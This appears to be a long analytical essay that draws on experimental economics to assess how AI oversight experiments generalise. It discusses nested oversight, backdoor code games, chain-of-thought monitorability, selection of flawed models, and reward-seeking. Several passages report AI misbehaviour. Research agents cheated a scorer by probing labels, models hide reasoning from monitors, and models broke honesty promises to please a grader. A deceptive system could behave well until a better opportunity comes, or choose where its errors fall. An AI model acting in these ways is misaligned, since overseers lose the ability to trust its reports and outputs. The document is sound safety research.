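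#### Oversight in several steps

Nested oversight might let an overseer manage a much stronger system by dividing the wide capability gap between them into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose that an overseer has a 400-point lead over an opponent of the same general ability, and that both slopes are 1. Against a system 400 points more capable, the lead is gone and the overseer wins half the time. With one intermediate model, the overseer at each link has a lead of 200 points and wins 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds with a probability of

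0.76 × 0.76 = 58%

A chain of three links does slightly worse, at 56%, because there is one more place for it to break.

Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to calculate the best number of links for each game and how often the best chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points.

| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Calculated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
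| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is much higher than the rest partly because a judge can score 50% by tossing a coin. In the other games, a player acting at random almost never wins, so 10% there takes some skill. According to the project's shorter summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, success soon falls towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, but in debate it can't fall much below 50%.

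These rates are extrapolations. The models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap between any two was 274 points. The calculation assumes that the lines stay straight outside this range and that neither side's rating levels off. It also assumes that the links succeed or fail independently, but if one model deceives its overseer and then oversees the next model, the later links may be worthless. The experiments tested only single steps, not a chain, and used opponents that had instructions to deceive.

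The backdoor code game shows that a trend can continue for the wrong reason. More capable opponents won more often because they wrote more backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better. Once nearly every backdoor works, the trend should flatten. If later models also learn to hide their backdoors, it could rise again, and faster. We can't tell from the fitted slope which will happen, and researchers found the cause of the trend only by examining the failed attempts separately.

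### From small models to a production model

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to transfer an oversight method from small models to a commercial one. They began with a weak-to-strong experiment, in which a model with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) supervised one with 4 billion in predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. The best reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23, meaning that the larger model closed 23% of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling.

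Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over as independent agents. Each could propose ideas, run experiments, submit predictions for scoring, and share findings and code with the others. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point. After five more days, with 800 hours of combined work and a cost of about $18,000, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. Agents without separate starting points soon converged on a few similar ideas and made less progress, though they still nearly tripled the human score.

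The researchers next applied two of the agents' methods to new data, where the models judged whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They could adjust a method's settings but not its components. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human-tuned result. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's judgement before training, and that judgement was much poorer for code.

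The last step was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production system, using data about which answers people found helpful. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical report calls it one of the top performers and identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78 on the original chat data. It was therefore apparently not the method that produced the scores of 0.94 and 0.47.

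This method tries to correct the supervisor's mistakes before the student learns from them. It prompts the untrained large model to choose the better of two answers, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates the probability that each of the supervisor's labels is wrong, based on the supervisor's confidence and whether the large model chose the same answer. It uses these estimates to correct the labels, trains the student on them, and then corrects them again using the student's predictions.

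On the production data, the large model had only weak preferences between the answers, so the method had little to correct the labels with. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew. They had asked it to answer A or B without reasoning first, and they had tried only one of the agents' ideas. More generally, they say, the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

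The trial can't show that size was the problem, because the model, the data and the training system all changed together. Researchers could isolate the effect of size by trying the same method on the same data with models of increasing size. Researchers who screen methods on small models could also make the opposite mistake and discard some that would be useful later. Methods that use reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models because those models weren't capable enough, but Wen and colleagues think the methods might work on larger ones.

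Some of the apparent success on the chat data may have been luck, as with the best-performing of many social programmes. The agents could submit as many predictions for scoring as they liked, and some trained models from many random starting points and kept the best. Others cheated more directly. One agent changed its answer to a single question and worked out the correct label from whether the score went up. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but unlimited scoring still makes 0.97 less reliable than the results on new data.

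A follow-up from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had more success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent had to improve results on three to five tests at once, and its total score was zero if any one of them didn't improve. For all ten behaviours, the top method also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements held on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't generalise.

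Chen and colleagues warn that each winning score is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150. If 150 equally good methods each had a score with a standard error of 3 points, the best score would exceed its true value by about 8 points on average. The unseen test is therefore better evidence. A factor of 4.7 is also a modest increase, equivalent to going from 3 billion parameters to about 14 billion.

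In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found training data that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The search took place on the larger model itself, so the results didn't have to transfer from a smaller one. However, this approach requires an automatic score that remains valid for the stronger model, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%.

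### Forecasting failures across millions of uses

A test can miss a failure because it has too few trials. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 trials and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since a system with that rate would pass all 1,000 trials about 5% of the time. At 10 million uses a day, that rate would cause 30,000 failures daily.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to predict how a model will behave when it receives more questions than a test included. Researchers estimate how likely the model is to misbehave in response to each test question, rather than recording only whether it did. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones matter most because a model with millions of users will eventually receive some unusually dangerous questions. Researchers measure how the largest probability grows as they include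 more questions, then extend that trend to the number expected in real use.

In a simplified example, the riskiest of 100 questions might produce the behaviour once in 10 million attempts, the riskiest of 1,000 once in a million, and the riskiest of 10,000 once in 100,000. If the pattern continued, the riskiest of 10 million questions would produce it about once in 100 attempts. The developer would have reason to expect failures in ordinary use even though none had occurred in testing.

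The forecast depends on the test questions resembling the ones people will ask later. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests taking them from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real questions arrive. A sample may also be too small to include the extreme cases the trend is supposed to describe. Users also change their behaviour. If someone publishes a question that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, thousands of others can copy it the next day, so one of the rarest questions becomes common.

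This is probably the easiest of the three kinds of growth to forecast, because the system tested is the same one in use. A forecast for one model is much less informative about its successor.

Repeated use also makes small failure rates add up. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which a single failure of oversight would mean losing control for good. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failure in n attempts is

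(1 − p)^n

If oversight succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that it succeeds every time falls to 50% after 69 attempts. Such oversight would be inadequate if developers had to rely on it every week, because the chance of a permanent loss of control would exceed 50% in about 16 months.

### When a trend reverses

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. An early example came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. When Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced it in 2021, the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, apparently because they were better at imitating what people write. Later work found tasks on which performance fell as models grew, then recovered in still larger ones. Someone who had tested only small models, or only mid-sized ones, would have predicted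 the wrong direction.

Making a model larger and training it more can also have opposite effects. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. This works less well if a model can control what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI found that larger models were somewhat better at controlling it, but that models got worse at this with more training after pretraining and with longer thinking. Whether a scaled-up system should be easier or harder to monitor therefore depends on which of these increased.

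Early evidence on visible reasoning was fairly encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability*, another OpenAI study, found that monitors that read a model's reasoning caught more than those that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. By late 2026 the outlook was worse. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. The following month, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. AISI thinks other methods can't yet fully replace monitoring visible reasoning.

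## What changes when the stakes rise?

Economists usually pay laboratory participants a few hours' wages at most, but the decisions they want to predict may involve a year's salary or the future of a company. Critics therefore object that people who are generous or careless with small sums might behave differently with large ones. The same objection applies to experiments on AI oversight, where a model has little to gain by deceiving its overseer and harms nobody if it succeeds.

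### A model of money and morality

Levitt and List assume that people choose the action that gives them the most utility, meaning overall satisfaction:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

- a is the action.
- v is the stakes, or how much money the decision involves.
- n is the strength of the social norms and laws against the action.
- s is how closely other people scrutinise it.
- W is the utility a person gets from the action's effect on their wealth.
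- M is the moral payoff, which is negative when a person does something they consider wrong.

Stronger norms and closer scrutiny both make the moral term M more negative for a selfish act. If a choice has no moral side, such as whether to buy a stock fund or a bond fund, M drops out and the person maximises wealth.

The stakes v appear in both terms. A larger sum makes selfishness more profitable but also more harmful to others. Levitt and List note that people are much more forgiving of shoplifting than of embezzling millions. The effect of higher stakes therefore depends on whether the profit or the moral objection grows faster.

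The dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger, shows how this works. Suppose a is the share given away, so the dictator keeps (1 − a)v. Suppose also that the moral payoff is −m(½ − a)², which is zero for an equal split and becomes more negative as the split becomes more selfish. The number m is the weight of the moral concern. Utility is highest where a small change in a makes no difference to it:

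−v + 2m(½ − a) = 0

a = ½ − v / (2m)

The dictator gives a smaller share if v grows faster than m. If m is 50 when the sum is $10, the shares are as follows.

| What happens to the moral weight m | Share of $10 | Share of $40 | Share of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| It doubles when the sum quadruples | 40% | 30% | 18% |
| It grows in proportion to the sum | 40% | 40% | 40% |

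Levitt and List expect money to matter more as the stakes rise, so m grows more slowly than v, as in the first two rows. They add that this need not always happen. In a model by Rabin, concern for fairness disappears once the stakes are high enough, while in one by Ledyard the stakes make no difference. The prediction depends on an assumption about m, and only experiments can show whether it is right.

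### What happened when experimenters raised the sums

In one dictator experiment that Levitt and List cite, the median gift fell from 40% to 20% when the sum rose from $10 to $100. In another, gifts did not visibly differ between $10 and $40. Together these results look much like the middle row of the table, but the evidence for the fall is weak. *The effect of stakes in distribution experiments* (Carpenter, Verhoogen and Burks, 2005), which reports the first experiment, concludes that the stakes had no effect. Only 19 students divided $10 and 21 divided $100. The average gift fell from 33% to 25%, and a difference of this kind would arise by chance about 39% of the time if the stakes didn't matter.

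Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants. In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum with a responder, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. Higher stakes reduced dictators' gifts by an average of 0.14 standard deviations, and by more in studies that raised the stakes further. That is about 3 percentage points, given how much gifts varied in the experiment by Carpenter and colleagues. An experimenter would need roughly 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small.

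Offers in the ultimatum game hardly changed when the stakes rose, with an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations. Proposers have a selfish reason to stay generous, since they lose more from a rejection when the sum is large.

Higher stakes have a clearer effect on responders. In *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, Slonim and Roth (1998) ran their experiment in the Slovak Republic, where low wages let them vary the sum from 2.5 to 62.5 hours' pay. Each participant played ten rounds with different partners. Responders rejected 17.1% of offers at the lowest stakes, 12.1% at the middle level and 8.8% at the highest. In the first round, however, the stakes had no significant effect on offers or rejections. Offers in the higher-stakes groups then fell slowly as proposers gained experience, apparently because they learned that responders would accept less.

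Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, raised the stakes much further, to as much as about a year's salary. At the highest stakes, the rejection rate fell close to zero. Their design also encouraged proposers to make low offers, because an experiment can't measure how people respond to low offers if hardly anyone makes them. In Carpenter and colleagues' ultimatum games, responders rejected only one of 39 offers, so there were almost no rejections to compare.

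Fairness held up better in a version of the wage game, in which workers can repay a high wage with extra effort. *Do high stakes and competition undermine fair behaviour?* (Fehr, Tougareva and Fischbacher, 2014) reports an experiment in Moscow where participants in the high-stakes version earned two to three months' income. Wages were typically about three times the competitive prediction, both in that version and in one with a tenth of the stakes, and workers were not generally more selfish when the stakes were higher. But Parco, Rapoport and Stein found that higher stakes caused trust to break down in a different game.

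The model's prediction therefore holds for some games and some players, but the effects are often small. Raising the stakes tenfold may not show the effect of a thousandfold increase.

### More effort, but mostly the same mistakes

Higher stakes might also make people think more carefully. Someone overseeing a superhuman system would presumably take the job more seriously than a student answering quiz questions for a small bonus.

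*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants earned for good performance. The most common result was no change in average performance, although higher pay often made responses less variable. Introducing performance pay made a difference more often than raising it did.

Pay helped most when participants' performance was limited by a lack of effort. In one study, participants took a memory test on accountants' checks. Those who earned money for each correct answer recalled 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee, but they were hardly any better at recognising items on a list. Extra effort can also make performance worse. In another study, participants had a simple formula that predicted which students had won honours and was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly used the formula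 and got 66% right, while paid participants relied more often on their own judgement and got 63% right.

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested much larger rewards on 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some could earn a bonus of $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, more than a month's income for a typical participant. The larger bonus made people spend about 40% longer on each question, but in five of the six tasks it made no statistically detectable difference to the number of errors. Error rates with the larger bonus were still between 40% and 90%. The exception was a test in which the obvious answer is wrong and a little reflection reveals the right one.

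Sixty-eight economists and students had predicted that a normal bonus would improve performance by about 25% compared with no bonus, and that the very large one would improve it by another 25%. Someone who assumes that human overseers will do much better once the stakes are real may be making the same mistake.

One of the tasks asked how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if she tests positive. Suppose 1% of women screened have the disease, and the test detects 80% of these cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Among 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it will test positive, so a positive result means only about an 8% chance of cancer. Most participants gave a much higher figure. An overseer has to make the same calculation when a monitor flags a rare kind of misbehaviour, and most people evidently don't get it right even when offered a large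 bonus.

### When is a reward large enough?

Experimental economists have long required rewards to be salient and dominant. A reward is salient if it depends on what participants do and they understand how. A fee for turning up is not salient, because participants receive it whatever they choose. A reward is dominant if it outweighs participants' other motives, such as boredom or a wish to finish early. Suppose working out the best bid in an auction would earn a participant an extra 10 cents, but the participant would only make the effort for 50 cents. The participant will guess, and the experiment will reveal little about how people bid when it matters. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would make the effort worthwhile.

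Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, treats the claim that payoffs are adequate as an auxiliary hypothesis, an assumption that experimenters test along with the theory itself. If the result contradicts the theory, its defenders can reply that the payoffs were too small. Similarly, if an overseer catches every deception in an AI safety experiment, a critic can say that the system wasn't trying hard enough to deceive.

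Money also adds to participants' existing motives and isn't a neutral substitute for them. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, argues that economists have become too attached to paying participants. Low pay can displace a person's own wish to do well, and very high pay can make people perform worse under pressure.

The dispositions that AI models acquire in training also affect how they behave in experiments. Commercial models have usually been trained extensively to be honest and helpful, and an instruction to defend a false answer competes with that training. Carro's group found in 2025 that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already believed. A debater assigned the wrong answer may therefore be weaker than one whose training had given it a settled aim of winning.

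Instructing a model to win is also a poor way to give it a strong disposition to win. Researchers can tell the model that a million dollars depends on the debate, but nothing about the model changes if it loses. The same is true of a participant who is paid a flat fee and asked to imagine playing for money. Training gives the outcome consequences, because it reinforces whatever the model did in the debates it won. With enough such training, the disposition to win can come to dominate the model's other dispositions, even if the reward is only a number. Researchers who need a stand-in for a deceptive system should therefore train a model to win, not just instruct it to act deceptively.

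### Prompted and trained debaters

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues used debaters that were told to argue for an answer but not trained to win. This allows comparisons across many models and tasks but leaves open whether the results would hold for debaters that had learned what persuades the judge.

Khan and colleagues tested a limited form of optimisation that didn't change the models. They had a debater write several versions of an argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as this selection made debaters more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

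In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had a model debate copies of itself about a story that the judge couldn't read, and trained it to favour arguments that the judge found convincing. The judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points compared with debates before this training. Training a consultant to persuade the same kind of judge brought no such improvement.

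In both experiments, optimisation helped debate more than consultancy. A researcher who had compared the two methods using only prompted models would have underestimated debate's advantage. They might also have thought consultancy safer than it is, because a prompted consultant exploits the judge's weaknesses less than an optimised one does.

These results are encouraging for debate, but both sides were equally well optimised, and a defender of the truth may not always have an equally good opponent. Debate also has a known theoretical weakness. The alignment team at UK AISI describes obfuscated arguments, which a dishonest debater can construct quickly but an honest one would need an impractically long time to refute. Training could lead a debater to such arguments, even if a prompted debater might never find them. UK AISI wants researchers to test whether this happens in practice.

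Training a stand-in to win doesn't guarantee that it has learned to play well. The training may have been too short, or the model may have avoided trying the behaviour that training would have reinforced, which researchers call exploration hacking. UK AISI suggests checking for this by keeping one player fixed and continuing to train its opponent. If the fixed player's results don't get significantly worse, that is some evidence that it was already playing well. If they collapse, its earlier success depended on a weak opponent. Economists do something similar when they raise the payoffs to see whether behaviour changes.

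### What the system gains and what a failure costs

In AI oversight, "high stakes" can refer to what a system could gain by misbehaving or to what people would lose if the overseer missed it. In Levitt and List's model, a higher v increases both the person's gain and the harm to others. In AI oversight, one can be large while the other is small. A system that fakes a test result to get a better score gains very little, but the failure could be disastrous if the test was for hospital software. A system might also gain a great deal from copying itself to another computer but be easy to stop.

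An experimenter can study how a system's potential gain affects its behaviour by giving it something to lose by behaving well. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) argues that only such scenarios test alignment properly. Its 904 scenarios include some where honesty would be embarrassing and others where accepting correction means abandoning a goal. Each of the 24 models tested behaved acceptably in between 43% and 90% of the scenarios. To measure the effect of the stakes, researchers would also need to vary them within a single scenario, for example by giving the same model the same opportunity to lie with a trivial goal in one version and an important one in the other.

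Measuring the harm from a missed failure requires a different kind of evidence. Making the system try harder to win doesn't show how much harm its successes would do, because that harm depends on which decisions the errors affect.

### Random errors and chosen errors

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and oversight keeps its error rate to 1%, so that 100 decisions are wrong. Suppose also that 100 of the 10,000 decisions are critical, meaning that a mistake in any of them would be very costly. If errors fall at random, the expected number of critical errors is

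100 × 0.01 = 1

A system that is 99% accurate makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. If 100 of those decisions are critical and the errors fall at random, there is a 37% chance that no critical decision is wrong and less than a 1% chance that five or more are. If the system can recognise the critical decisions and choose where to go wrong, it can get all 100 of them wrong and still be 99% accurate.

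In general, let N be the number of decisions, K the number of critical ones and e the error rate. Then

random errors: e × K critical errors on average

chosen errors: up to e × N critical errors, or K if that is smaller

If errors are random, a 1% error rate is low enough to limit the system to one critical error on average. A developer would have to reduce the rate to 0.01% to ensure the same limit if the system can choose when to make its errors.

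The difference is smaller if the system is bad at telling which decisions matter. Suppose it can only identify 200 decisions that might be critical, half of which are, and it makes its 100 errors at random among those 200. It would get about 50 critical decisions wrong. More capable systems will probably be better at recognising critical decisions, so a method with a constant error rate could become more dangerous as systems improve.

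An overall accuracy score can't distinguish the two cases. If researchers check 1,000 of the decisions at random, they will find about 10 errors either way. About 10 of the decisions in the sample will be critical, and all of them will be wrong if the system is choosing its errors. Reporting the error rate for critical decisions separately would reveal the problem, as long as researchers know which decisions are critical and the system doesn't behave differently on the ones they check.

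UK AISI raises the same problem for mathematical guarantees about oversight. It hopes to prove that training with enough resources, such as good human data and a large enough model, will produce an honest system. Even if this works, the proof would usually guarantee success only at a rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. Standard theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed across cases, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced system could control where they occur.

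A guarantee about the average case is sufficient only if no small group of outputs can do great harm. One way to arrange this, which UK AISI mentions, is to average over many outputs and never act on a single one. If each critical decision depended on 1,000 outputs, a system that made all 100 of its errors on one decision would corrupt only a tenth of the outputs behind it. This could work for estimating a quantity, but it is less useful for tasks like writing a program, where one bad line may be enough to do great harm.

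### What low-stakes tests can still show

Low-stakes tests are most reliable for questions about ability. The Nairobi experiment suggests that a larger reward probably won't help an overseer who can't follow an argument. Stakes also seem to make little difference in some markets. Slonim and Roth also ran a bidding game at all three levels of stakes, and each time the price quickly reached what theory predicted. Experimenters can therefore learn a good deal about which mistakes overseers make without putting anything valuable at risk.

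Experiments on weaker systems can also rank oversight methods, if the models standing in for superhuman systems have been trained enough to make winning their dominant goal. The prize can be worthless outside the experiment, as long as these models search for each method's weaknesses as thoroughly as a real adversary would.

A failure at low stakes is good evidence that an AI system is capable of misbehaving in that way, and a reason to worry about larger temptations. But the system could misbehave less often when the stakes are high. In Levitt and List's model of human behavior, moral concerns can carry more weight as the harm grows. An AI system might similarly cheat on a trivial coding exercise but refuse to falsify the results of a drug trial.

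Good behaviour at low stakes is the hardest result to interpret, because a system with bad aims may have a reason to behave well until a better opportunity comes. Suppose it could gain 1 unit by misbehaving now, with a 10% chance that its overseer would notice and deny it a later opportunity worth 1,000 units. The expected cost of misbehaving is

0.10 × 1,000 = 100 units

so the system does better by waiting. When the later opportunity arrives, it has nothing more valuable left to protect. A thousand small tasks completed honestly would be just what one would expect from this system, and also from one that was honest throughout.

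## How does selection change the systems under study?

Laboratory experiments in economics mostly involve people who answered an invitation, whereas markets consist of people who chose to enter and did well enough to stay. The two groups may respond differently even when the rules and the stakes are the same. Experiments on AI have a similar problem. Developers select the systems they release through training and testing, but researchers often experiment on models that haven't been through that process, or on flawed models they built themselves.

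### Randomisation only covers the people who take part

Experimenters assign participants to a treatment or a control group at random so that the two groups are alike on average. Al-Ubaydli and List point out that this happens only after people have agreed to take part. Let Y₁ be a person's outcome with the treatment and Y₀ the outcome without it, and let p be 1 for people who take part and 0 for everyone else. The experiment estimates

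E[Y₁ − Y₀ | p = 1]

which is the average effect among participants. To apply the result to everyone else, an economist has to assume that the average effect is the same when p = 0.

Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor families, illustrates two kinds of selection bias. Parents who care a great deal about education may be more likely to enrol their children, who would do better than other children even without the programme. This ordinary selection bias misleads anyone who compares enrolled children with the rest. Random assignment among the children whose parents signed up removes it, but treatment-specific selection bias can remain. This second bias arises when the people who take part respond differently to the treatment itself than others would. For example, parents might enrol their children because they correctly expect the programme to help those children more than it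 would help others.

Suppose the average test scores are as follows.

| Children | Without the programme | With the programme | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents sign up | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Parents don't sign up | 50 | 53 | +3 |

Someone who compares enrolled children with the rest will find a difference of 70 − 50 = 20 points, half of which is ordinary selection bias. A randomised trial among the families who sign up will measure an effect of 10 points, which is correct for those families. If half of all families sign up and the government then extends the programme to everyone, the average effect will be only 6.5 points.

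A natural field experiment avoids this bias because the subjects don't decide whether to join the study. But their earlier choices still affect who is in the sample. An experiment on unsuspecting visitors to a sports-card show covers only the kind of people who go to such shows.

Experimenters also choose which participants to keep. Khan and colleagues, for instance, tested recruits before letting them judge debates, so they measured how much debate helps people who can pass such a test. A company that hired reviewers less selectively might see a different benefit from debate.

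### Charity auctions that donors could refuse to join

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays what they bid, but only the highest bidder gets the prize. This seems well suited to a charity, because the charity also keeps the losing bids. In an ordinary auction, a donor who outbids a rival stops the rival's money from reaching the charity, so people who care about the cause have a reason to hold back.

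Goeree and others (2005) and Engers and McManus (2007) concluded from theory that all-pay auctions should raise more money than other methods. Orzen found the same in laboratory experiments, as did Schram and Onderstal. Then Carpenter, Holmes and Matthews tried all-pay auctions at fundraisers for American preschools, and Onderstal, Schram and Soetevent tried them door to door with Dutch households. In both field studies, the all-pay auction raised less than an alternative.

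Kessler and Vesterlund trace the conflict to one assumption. The theory and the laboratory experiments had assumed that everyone would take part, but real donors could decline, and many did. The money a charity raises per household is

share of households that take part × average payment from those that do

Suppose participants pay an average of $6 in an all-pay auction and $5 under another method. In a laboratory where everyone has to take part, the all-pay auction raises more. But if 10% of households join the all-pay auction and 15% respond to the other method, the auction raises 60 cents per household approached and the other method raises 75 cents. With these payments, the all-pay auction raises less whenever its participation rate is below five-sixths of the other method's. The door-to-door study fits this pattern, since the households that contributed gave almost as much in the all-pay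 auction as under the other methods, but far fewer contributed in the auction.

Experimenters can reproduce the problem in a laboratory once they look for it. When Corazzini and colleagues gave participants different starting amounts of money, participation in the all-pay auction fell in the laboratory too. But the field results came first, as they did for the speed of the clock in Dutch auctions.

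People who supervise AI systems can also skip the work. In a debate experiment, the judge reads every debate, but a busy reviewer at a company might approve the answer without reading the transcript. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors when they read a debate, 60% when they complete a short checklist, and none when they do neither. If they read half the debates but complete 90% of the checklists, debate will catch 40% of all errors and the checklist 54%. An experiment that required everyone to read the debates would wrongly rank debate above the checklist.

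### Experienced traders and chief executives

Markets can also change people, or drive some of them out. At a sports-card show, List gave people one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. He assigned the collectibles at random, so about half the people should have wanted to swap. About 45% of professional dealers swapped, but only about 23% of ordinary visitors did. The visitors showed the endowment effect, a tendency to value something more because one owns it.

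This comparison can't distinguish learning from selection. Dealers may have lost the endowment effect through practice, or people who showed it may have made poor dealers and left the trade. In a later experiment, List gave a random subset of inexperienced collectors incentives to trade more often. Their endowment effect weakened, so experience explains at least part of the difference.

Fehr and List compared chief executives from Costa Rica's coffee industry with students in a game of trust. One player sends money to another, the experimenter increases the sum, and the second player decides how much to return. The executives sent more and returned more than the students, so a researcher who used students to predict how much executives trust each other would have underestimated it. But threats changed behavior in the same direction in both groups. Players returned less when the sender threatened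 to fine them for returning too little, and they were most generous when the sender could have made that threat and chose not to.

Professionals don't always come closer to economic theory than students do. Kessler and Vesterlund cite Fréchette's review of 13 studies that compared the two groups in standard laboratory games. The professionals' behaviour was closer to the theory in only one. Dyer, Kagel and Levin found that professional bidders also suffer from the winner's curse. People who survive in an industry can cope with its particular conditions, but they may rely on customs and information that are missing from an abstract game. Similarly, an AI system that passes a test has shown that it can handle the conditions of that test, but not necessarily others.

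### The flaws that are left after a test

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 candidate models, 50 of which have a hidden flaw. A safety test catches 45 of the flawed models, a catch rate of 90%, and passes the other five along with all 950 sound models. The share of flawed models falls from 5% before the test to about 0.5% among those that pass. But if the developer runs the same test again on the five flawed models that passed, it will catch none of them, because their flaws are the ones it misses.

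This assumes that a model gets the same result every time. If the test had missed the five purely by chance, a second run would probably catch four or five of them. In general, let c be the probability that a single run catches a particular flawed model. Among the flawed models that survive the first run, the share that a second run will catch is, on average,

E[c(1 − c)] / E[1 − c]

where E is the average over all the flawed models. Suppose the test always catches 40 of the 50 and has an even chance with each of the other ten. It will still catch 45 on average the first time, but only half of the survivors the second time. All three cases have the same 90% catch rate at first, so that figure doesn't tell a developer how well the test will work on models that have already passed it.

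Treatment-specific selection bias therefore affects detection methods as well as social programmes. Researchers measure how well a method works on the flawed models they have, but the developer needs to know how well it works on flawed models that passed earlier tests.

Developers also usually train a model that fails until it passes, rather than discarding it. Suppose this extra training removes the flaw from 15 of the 45 models that failed and teaches the other 30 to pass the test with the flaw intact. All 1,000 models now pass, but 35 are flawed, seven times as many as when the developer discarded the failures.

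Selection continues after an AI system is released. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes how a customer gives the next job to the copy of an agent that completed the last one, while a platform cuts off a copy that breaks a rule. Training loops similarly carry forward the copies whose actions earned a reward. The paper represents all of these procedures by how often each action is rewarded in each situation. When an automated scorer checks only whether the agent finished the task, it always rewards finishing, even when the agent should have stopped.

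### Training that favours pleasing the grader

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) works out when selecting the best-scoring answers makes a model's behaviour worse. Suppose a model writes k answers and a scorer picks the one with the highest score. If the probability that an answer is misaligned never falls as its score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and increasing k never makes it less likely to be misaligned. If that probability never rises with the score, selection has the opposite effect.

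For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user and the scorer always prefers flattery. The chosen answer will be honest only if all k answers are honest, so the chance of flattery is

1 − 0.8^k

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of flattering the user in each independently sampled answer, and a scorer that always ranks flattering answers above honest ones selects one. The chance that the selected answer is flattering is 20% with one answer to choose from, 59% with four and 97% with 16. If the scorer always ranked honest answers higher, the chance with four answers would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The same amount of selection can almost eliminate a fault or make it nearly universal, depending on which answers the scorer ranks higher.

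Training may also teach a model to pursue whatever earns approval from the grader, the process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves exactly like one that shares the developer's aims. Both pass every test and get the same reward, so neither testing nor training can distinguish between them.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents implying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The models came from two stages of the reinforcement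 learning that OpenAI used to make o3 more capable, and they had received no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues also found an upward trend across 14 coding evaluations in tests of harmless choices of programming style, although its strength varied between evaluations. These results apply to coding tasks and to models that OpenAI had not yet trained to be safe, so they don't show how often a released model would break a promise. But a less trained stand-in can mislead, since an experimenter who had only the early model would have seen a modest preference for the grader and might have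 expected the later model to behave similarly.

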